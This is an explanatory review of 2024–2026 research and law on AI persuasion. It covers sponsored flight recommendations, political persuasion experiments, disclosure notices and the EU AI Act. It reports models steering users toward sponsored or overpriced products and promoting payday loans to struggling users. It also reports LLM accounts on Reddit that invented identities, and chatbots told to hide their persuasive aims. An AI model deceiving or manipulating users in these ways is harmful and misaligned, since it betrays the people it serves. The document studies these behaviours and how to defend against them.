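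The user in these simulations wanted to fly to Mumbai. The system prompt told the model that it worked for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. It could recommend a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one with a similar schedule costing $500 to $700. Maier's team ran this scenario 100 times on each of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

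| What the user added | Recommended the sponsored flight: ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

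The request for a table almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations, but it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without the table. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table alone, so most of the effect may have come from the user stating a clear criterion. The defence suits flights, where many people want the lowest price. It is harder to say what a model should put in a table of novels, and a biased model could still choose which books to include.

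The exact rates are also uncertain because another AI model identified the flight each reply recommended. Depending on the model used, the rate without any added request ranged from 47% to 71% for the same replies from the open-weight models. The rate with the table stayed between 1% and 2%.

Companies can reduce the problem themselves, though less effectively in this test. With a system prompt to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. Users can't rely on the model to disclose sponsorship. When the user had asked for a different airline, GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored flight in 79 of 100 trials and clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of those.

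The models' recommendations depended more on the customer's wealth than on the site's profits. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in about 90% when the user had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made little difference. The model seems to have adjusted for what users could afford, but it still steered wealthier users toward overpaying.

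Another test examined whether the models would promote a harmful product to a user who described being in financial trouble. The system prompt told them to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts cover any reply that mentioned one of the lenders or their type of loan, so they could include a few warnings against the lenders or loans.

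Maier and colleagues argue that comparison tables would do little to help people offered payday loans, because someone who needs money urgently can't shop around. They think only safety training, which teaches a model to refuse such promotions, would protect these users. But they didn't add the request for a table to the payday-loan conversations, so it is unknown whether a table would have helped.

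## Political persuasion the user did not ask for: from the laboratory to daily use, 2024 to 2026

While people who ask a chatbot to find them a book have already raised the subject a bookseller wants to discuss, few people ask one to change their mind about taxes or immigration. Researchers have therefore usually paid people to have a political conversation with a chatbot, and these experiments have found sizeable effects. A field experiment published in November 2026 found a much smaller effect among people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. The chatbot argued against one of each user's political views, but only when the subject came up.

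### Paid conversations about politics

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran what is probably the largest of the paid experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Tens of thousands of British adults said how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 LLMs, and rated it again. The researchers had told each model which side to argue for. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) puts the average shift, relative to a control group, at around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was more persuasive than a single written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

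Models were more persuasive when their answers included more factual claims. Larger models did better, but extra training in persuasion mattered more than size, and tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background added little. Some of the claims were false, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* notes that the harder the chatbots tried to persuade people, the less accurate their claims became.

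David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested chatbots during three election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to the Swiss magazine PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*. The conversations lasted about six minutes. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the larger effect at roughly four times that of an average political advertisement in 2016 and 2020.

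The shifts were about 10 points in Canada and Poland in 2025. Rand told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten British policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

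| Who did the persuading | Shift in agreement, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

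In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But the canvassers had to type, so they lost any advantage of meeting people face to face.

### What participants knew

The researchers recruited participants for the *Nature* experiments and *The Levers of Political Persuasion* on gig-work platforms and told them in advance that they would be talking to an AI, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

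People can know that a chatbot is an AI system without knowing what it is trying to do. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief in the theory still fell by 9.1 points, with no detectable difference from participants who had no warning. But such notices can reduce persuasion on other subjects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing the chatbot's purpose reduced it by 6.8 points.

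The researchers also paid people to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure", so it does not test whether people would agree to such a conversation. Once a political conversation with a chatbot has begun, though, people seem willing to continue it without further pay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants could collect their fixed fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes.

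In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Rand put the figure for the American election experiment at about a third.

### The University of Zurich's hidden accounts

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used the forum to test AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 comments written by LLMs as if they came from ordinary users.

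*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. For some comments, a model first guessed a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. For every post, LLMs drafted 16 replies and another LLM picked the best. The account posted that reply after a random delay, presumably to make it look like a person had written it. At least some of the models had instructions to disregard the ethics of what they were doing.

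The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators objected that the researchers had hidden the automation, invented identities and profiled users without their consent. They told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts used in it. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

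Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. In 43% of comments the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. In 65% it appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. The account disagreed with or corrected the user in 93% of comments, but in 73% it also conceded a point or agreed with something.

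The AI comments more often included claims of authority than human replies on the forum did, and they were more combative. They also included invented personal experiences, but relied less on personal experience and more on outside sources than the human replies did.

An invented life story hides the use of AI and also gives readers a false reason to trust a comment, such as the belief that a trauma counsellor wrote it. This is trickery in Noggle's sense, even if every argument in the comment is sound.

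The experiment took place outside a laboratory, so it would be valuable evidence if its results were reliable. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, reported that the AI comments had changed more minds than human ones. But the team never published its results, so the claim has not been peer-reviewed. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because the released comments aren't labeled with the model or method that produced each one.

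The deltas are also a poor measure of persuasion. A user can award one for a minor point, and nobody checked whether the person still held the new opinion a week later. People on this forum have asked strangers to argue with them, so even an accurate count of deltas would be weak evidence about people who have not. The count would also not separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of false identities.

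### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued back

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion on people who had not asked for a debate. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without disclosing that it was designed to. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

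| What people experienced | Shift in attitudes, in SD | Shift on a two-way policy question, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, hidden persuasion would have moved people by 0.7 points and the open conversation by 7.2. The small effect of hidden persuasion is much more informative because a single open conversation did move people from the same pool of participants. If Kalla had tested only the hidden arguments, the small effect could have meant that people's views on this policy were too firm for anything to change.

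Timing may explain some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, so people probably answered the final survey soon after it, while they could have seen some of the hidden arguments weeks earlier. If only 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, that effect would shrink to 0.14 SD, still about four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

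Kalla's abstract gives no margin of error for the 0.034 SD effect, but the size of the experiment allows a rough estimate. With three equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier opinions, the margin would be about 0.085 SD in either direction, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 0.12 SD. Adjusting for earlier opinions would narrow this range. Even an effect of 0.12 SD would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

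### How often the subject came up

The abstract also leaves open how often the policy came up and how many users noticed the arguments. Both affect what the result means. Many people could use a chatbot for eight weeks to write emails and plan dinners without ever mentioning economic policy, and the hidden instruction would then have no effect on them. The average shift across the whole group is:

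**Average effect = share of users with whom the subject came up × effect on those users**

Several combinations would produce the same 0.034 SD.

| Share of users with whom the subject came up | Effect on those users, in SD |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If the subject came up with everyone, hidden arguments barely worked even on people who read them. If it came up with only one user in ten, they worked about as well as an open conversation, but the chatbot had few chances to use them. In that case, a company or government could persuade more people by telling its chatbot to raise the subject, or by choosing one that people already ask about.

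Brevity is another possible reason for a weak effect. An argument slipped into an answer about something else can't easily run to hundreds of words over several exchanges, and the AI in the debating experiment lost its advantage when it had to be brief. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the chatbot's replies did not detectably weaken their effect, but the shorter conversations still contained an average of 588 words from the AI, all of them about the conspiracy theory.

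Users may also have noticed that Kalla's chatbot was trying to persuade them, since it always argued against what they already believed. Jakesch and colleagues found with their writing assistant that people are more likely to notice a slant they disagree with. The small effect would be good news about people's judgement if many of Kalla's participants recognised the chatbot's aim and resisted it, but the result would be weak evidence of how well they could resist if hardly anyone saw an argument.

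### Attention as the bottleneck

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had made a similar argument in September, saying that persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

Any campaign or intelligence agency can use these models. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if they persuaded people as well outside the laboratory as in it, there should be signs by now, and he finds none.

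The US midterm elections of November 2026 offer some support. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on the social network X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, who also co-wrote the analysis of the Reddit comments, told CNA that the first hurdle was reaching people and that most small operations would probably fail to do so. This is better evidence about clumsy operations than about successful ones, because people who have been covertly persuaded don't know they have anything to report.

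Campaign texts give a rough idea of how much attention open persuasion gets. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that uses AI to text voters, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. If each conversation worked as well as those in the American election experiment, where one person in 25 changed their voting intention, the texts would have changed about 1,400 intentions. If only a third of that effect lasted a month, fewer than 500 would still be changed by then.

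Real text conversations may well be less persuasive, because nobody pays voters to take part and those who reply may already support the candidate. But some people receive several texts, so the share of people who reply could be higher than 1.2%.

The cost of persuasion also suggests that attention is scarce. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. An AI system can produce arguments for almost nothing, so much of the $48 to $75 is probably spent on getting people to listen.

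But the same figures support the reply to Simon and Tadepalli that persuasion embedded in a useful product can reach people who would refuse a debate. An open conversation moved people 0.36 SD in Kalla's experiment, and eight weeks of hidden arguments moved them 0.034 SD. The open approach therefore has the larger average effect only if more than about 9% of the people approached agree to talk (0.034 ÷ 0.36). On the two-way policy question, the threshold is about 5%. If only 1.2% agree, open conversations would move the whole population by an average of 0.004 SD, an eighth of the effect of the hidden arguments.

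So the attention bottleneck limits open persuasion by chatbots more than it limits hidden persuasion. But far fewer people can attempt the hidden kind. Anyone with a list of telephone numbers can send campaign texts, while only someone who controls a chatbot that millions of people already use can put arguments into the everyday answers they get.

### Small shifts across many users

Jaidka and Ahmed argue that a small average effect can still matter if it applies to enough people, and they note that AI text is cheap to produce and easy to deploy widely.

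According to a Pew survey from February 2026, cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, 42% of American adults use chatbots to look for information. At that rate, a hypothetical electorate of 100 million, evenly split over a policy, would include 42 million users, of whom 21 million would oppose the policy. If every chatbot secretly argued for it for eight weeks and 1% of those opponents changed sides, in line with Kalla's result, 210,000 people would switch. Support would rise from 50% to 50.21%, a lead of 0.42 percentage points.

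That would decide a very close referendum and few other votes. A single company with a quarter of the users would change about 52,500 minds and produce a lead of roughly 0.1 points. Rival companies might push in opposite directions, and a changed opinion on one policy doesn't always change a vote.

The calculation also depends on Kalla's estimate, which is uncertain. If the true effect is zero, nobody switches, and if it is 0.12 SD, more than 700,000 people could. An eight-week experiment does not show whether the effects of such arguments would add up over years or whether people would forget old arguments as fast as they met new ones. An effect this small is hard to detect. A simple experiment would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a shift of 0.034 SD.

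The scale argument also assumes that chatbots push everyone in the same direction, but real chatbots may push different users in different directions. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a preliminary audit in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterms from their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. This figure measures the slant of the answers, as rated by two AI judges, not any change in users' beliefs.

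The slant came from what the answers emphasised, so a user would have trouble spotting it. If it does affect opinions, it would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The two groups might then grow further apart while the overall vote hardly moved, and a calculation like the one above would show almost no effect.

### Why a book may be easier to sell than a political view

Kalla's result seems to conflict with the book-choice experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where persuasive chatbots strongly affected what people chose. One explanation is that political views are harder to change. People have often held them for years and share them with friends and family. They also hear other arguments in the news, whereas the book buyers depended on the chatbot for much of what they knew about an unfamiliar catalogue.

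This can't be the whole explanation, because a single open conversation moved answers on Kalla's policy question by 21 points. The book buyers' task gave the chatbot a reason to talk about books throughout the session, and the buyers made their choice at the end. Kalla's participants had no such task, so their chatbot could bring up economic policy only when the conversation allowed it. The effect may therefore have been small more because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot than because they feel strongly about it.

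In a Yale study of about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly, 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate before the 2026 midterms. After users explained their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The 36% is weak evidence about ordinary use, because these people were taking part in a study of chatbots and elections. In an October Pew survey, 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for information about the election.

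But a voter who asks a chatbot for a recommendation wants an answer and may know little about the candidates. Biased search rankings had larger effects on people who barely knew the candidates, so a chatbot that secretly favoured one candidate might also have the most influence in a local race where few voters recognise the names. Kalla's experiment didn't test this, because its chatbot argued about a policy on which people already had a view.

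## Labels, warnings and the law: what telling users achieves, 2025 to 2026

A notice can tell users that they are using an AI system (identity disclosure) or what the system is trying to get them to think or do (intent disclosure). European law has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI since August 2026, but experiments suggest that this does little to weaken a persuasive message. In political conversations, stating a chatbot's purpose, or warning people that chatbots can be told to persuade, has roughly halved the persuasive effect.

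### "AI-generated" labels on written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some readers that an "expert AI model" had generated the text, others that a policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author.

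Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have reduced the effect slightly, but probably by no more than 18% (1.73 of 9.74 points).

Readers noticed the label. Of those who saw it, 94.6% believed that AI had written the text, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. But the word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and they collected the data in July 2024, when people had less experience of AI-written text.

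*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. This seemed to show that labels work, but people can think poorly of an argument and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos's team therefore measured participants' opinions before and after reading.

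Labels do seem to work on pictures. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there, so learning that AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it. A label doesn't give readers the same reason to doubt an argument, such as the case for paying student athletes, because an argument's strength doesn't depend on who wrote it.

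### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure in live conversations. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that it was trying to persuade them.

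One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and a banner throughout the conversation. A third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted part of the instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot received no information about which notice people had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to the notice.

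| What people saw | Change in support for the policy, in points | Share who recalled the notice |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 | – |
| AI label | 13.1 | 97.8% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 79.1% (the purpose) |

An experiment may find no statistically significant difference only because it was too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to disregard. They decided in advance to disregard effects of less than 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's starting views, they estimated the AI label's effect at 0.06 points. The 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, was well within those limits.

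The label gave people almost no new information, since 98% of those who saw no label still knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. In that group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Disclosing the purpose reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone. People who saw this notice weren't significantly angrier, but they reported more counterarguing, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot in their messages, about twice the share in the other groups. Reactance should make people angry, so these results better fit Petty and Cacioppo's finding that warnings prompt people to think of objections. But the researchers asked about counterarguing after they asked about the policy, so some people may have been explaining an opinion they had already formed.

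The experiment can't show which part of the longer notice worked, the disclosure that the campaign wanted to change people's minds or the disclosure that it had told its chatbot to hide this. Someone who would accept open advocacy might object to the concealment. A real campaign that had to disclose its purpose would probably drop the instruction to conceal it, and its notice might then have less effect.

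The notice was also accurate, because the researchers had written the chatbot's instructions and could quote them. They chose issues on which AI had been persuasive in an earlier experiment and required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, some people would see the notice and close the chat, which would protect them in a way this study couldn't measure.

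### A general warning before the conversation

A warning can describe LLMs in general without identifying a particular chatbot's aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The paper, dated September 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed.

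In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which relied on either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as gun checks or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Some of them also learned which side the chatbot would take.

| Experiment and warning | Reduction in attitude change, in points | 95% confidence interval |
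|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Fifteen questions, general warning | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Fifteen questions, general warning and the chatbot's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

On its own, the second experiment is consistent with anything from almost no protection to nearly 7 points. When Orchinik and Rand pooled both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. Naming the chatbot's side made no significant difference, although the second experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

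The figure of one half depends on how the results are combined. Pooling them in points gives a reduction of 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that unwarned people moved on average. Both ratios are approximate, because the two experiments differed greatly in how far unwarned people moved and the 8.42-point average is very uncertain.

The chatbot argued against people's starting opinion unless that opinion was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, so some of the 8.42 points may have nothing to do with the chatbot. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages suggest.

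Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance. The warning seems to have made people resist the conversation without turning them against AI in general. But everyone in these experiments talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, so the results can't show whether the warning would also make people dismiss a balanced answer.

### Where each notice loses its effect

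In the formula for notices, n is the share of people whom a notice alerts to the intent, and r is the fraction of the effect that those people resist. The notice therefore removes a share n × r of the effect, which can be roughly estimated from the studies.

| Notice | Share of the effect removed | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a written argument (Gallegos and colleagues) | None detected | 0% to 18% |
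| AI label on a chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | None detected | 0% to 16% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| General warning about persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | 46% | 33% to 58% |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels on books (Salvi and colleagues) | 15% | 0% to 33% |

In these figures, the whole change in people's opinions counts as the message's effect, except for the books, where a search engine provides the comparison. Most of the ranges also exclude uncertainty about the size of the effect the notice was meant to reduce.

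Almost everyone who used the British chatbot already knew it was an AI, so the label alerted few people. In the American experiment, most readers learned something new about the author from the label, but nothing about anyone's aim. Both labels therefore left n close to zero.

Telling users that they are reading AI output should matter more where they would otherwise mistake the machine for a person. A label on the University of Zurich's Reddit accounts would have exposed their life stories as invented, which is closer to labelling a fake photograph than to labelling an argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't apply to AI content in social media feeds, where users may not know who or what produced it.

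For the longer notice, the recall figures allow a separate estimate of r. The share of people who remembered an intent disclosure was about 78 percentage points higher in the group that saw one than in the group that saw only the AI label. If the notice worked only on people who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by 8.57 points, or about 65% of the 13.1 points. That would make n roughly 0.78 and r roughly 0.65. But some people may have resisted persuasion because of the notice and later forgotten it, in which case n would be higher and r lower.

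A general warning did not significantly help the users of Williams-Ceci's writing assistant, possibly because they had an essay to finish, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants could concentrate on the chatbot's argument. Warnings may also work less well on factual beliefs, since a warning made no detectable difference to the conspiracy believers studied in *Just the Facts*.

### Why the sponsored books are different

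The warning and labels in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment disclosed a purpose, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. Chance could account for some of the contrast with the political experiments. Salvi and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so their experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

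A better explanation may be Salvi and colleagues' suggestion that people took the labels as facts about the books, not the chatbot's behaviour. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice quoted the instructions and named the method of persuasion. But a shopper who saw "Sponsored" beside a novel didn't learn that the chatbot was also raising doubts about the other novels, the tactic most strongly associated with its success. About as many people in the labelled group as in the other persuasion groups were put off when they learned about the whole experiment afterwards, so they evidently learned something that the labels had not told them.

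People may also have had less reason to resist. The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, and in Wood and Quinn's analysis warnings had no effect when listeners cared little about the subject. But the political experiments don't fully support this explanation, because the notice still worked even though participants rated the importance of their assigned policy at only about 43 out of 100 on average.

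People in the political experiments also started with an opinion, which they could keep if they distrusted the chatbot's case for, say, a new tax. A shopper who distrusts a chatbot's praise for one novel still has to choose a book, and nearly everything they know about the alternatives comes from the same chatbot. A notice might work better here if it came with a neutral description of each book, which would give shoppers something else to rely on.

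Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing some shoppers the chatbot's full instructions and giving others the neutral descriptions. If the instructions alone halved the effect, the problem would be the wording of "Sponsored" labels.

### Habituation, false alarms and false notices

Each of these experiments showed people a notice for one task. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the notice to work less well as people get used to it. If r stayed at 0.65 but only one person in five still read the notice after a few months, the notice would remove 13% of the effect instead of about half. Nobody has yet measured how quickly this happens with chatbots.

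A general warning on every chatbot would also cause false alarms. If one conversation in a hundred involved hidden persuasion, the other 99 would carry a warning they didn't need. Users might learn to ignore the warnings or start to discount accurate answers. In an experiment described earlier, a warning about ChatGPT's political bias made people resist claims that most economists accept.

Notices that appear only on persuasive chatbots would avoid this, but their absence could wrongly reassure people. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites earlier research on fact-checking labels, which found that when a site labels some false stories but misses others, readers find the unlabelled false stories more believable. A persuasive chatbot could likewise seem more believable if its operator left out the notice.

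Disclosure would also hurt honest operators. People who saw the full notice in the British experiment found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign therefore has a reason to describe its chatbot as "providing information", which would be true of a chatbot that persuades with facts. Such a notice might increase trust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

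### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits certain kinds of manipulation. It has applied since February 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets it. A practice is illegal only if it meets every condition:

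- **An AI system on the market or in use.** The ban applies both to the company that provides the system and to a business that uses it, such as a recipe app.
- **A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.** Subliminal techniques include images flashed too briefly for people to notice, like those Vicary claimed to have used. Manipulative techniques exploit things such as cognitive biases. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission's guidelines say that a system can break the rule without its provider intending to manipulate anyone. They make an exception for incidental effects if the provider took appropriate precautions.
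- **Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique must aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, or have that effect. A minor influence isn't enough.
- **A different decision.** People must do something they would not otherwise have done.
- **Significant harm.** The decision must cause serious physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small harms accumulate.

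The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. They treat persuasion as lawful if it is transparent and accurate, even when it appeals to emotion. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

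The meal plan with the sponsored sauce would almost certainly fall outside this ban. A regulator might call the hidden payment deceptive, but a family that buys a slightly more expensive sauce hasn't suffered significant harm. The guidelines mention scale and cumulative effects, so millions of small losses could arguably be counted together, but the authority would still have to show significant harm. The same problem arises with a chatbot summary of a strike that leaves readers slightly more liberal. The default GPT-4o summaries shifted opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, but it is hard to identify a harmful decision that resulted.

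The payday-loan test by Maier and colleagues comes closer to a violation. Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines' examples include an algorithm that targets people in poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory financial products.

### What Article 50 makes chatbots disclose

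Article 50 of the same act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design a chatbot so that users learn they are dealing with an AI system by their first interaction, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains. This isn't required if it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) cover this duty and others concerning deepfakes and AI-written text.

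A chatbot that opens with "I'm an AI assistant" would meet the duty in both our examples. It wouldn't have to mention the sauce company's payment or an instruction to describe strikes favourably.

A news site that published the slanted summary to inform the public about a matter of public interest might have to disclose that AI wrote it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Gallegos and colleagues found that this kind of label had no detectable effect on persuasion.

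### Political advertising and consumer law

EU Regulation 2024/900 addresses the sponsor's purpose more directly. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria they use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots but would be a better model for them than identity labels.

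The regulation has no special rules for chatbots, but its definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means". If a party paid a chatbot company to slant answers about a strike before an election, those answers would arguably count as political advertising. The default GPT-4o summaries would not, because no one commissioned them or designed them to influence a vote.

European consumer law covers hidden advertising in a chatbot's answer, such as a recipe that recommends a brand of sauce because the brand paid for the mention. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, hiding the commercial intent of a message can be a misleading omission if the intent isn't clear from the context. The practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision, a much lower threshold than significant harm. The directive also bans unlabelled paid placements in search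 results and undisclosed paid promotion in media content. A chatbot's recipe may not fit either category, but the general rule on hidden commercial intent would still apply.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It was written for services such as social networks and marketplaces, and it is less clear when the ban covers a chatbot's answers.

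In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's test for deceptive advertising doesn't depend on the technology. A paid recommendation that looks like a chatbot's independent advice could mislead reasonable consumers, just as an unlabelled paid article could. Congress has not passed a general requirement to label AI content. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that two bills introduced in 2023 did not pass.

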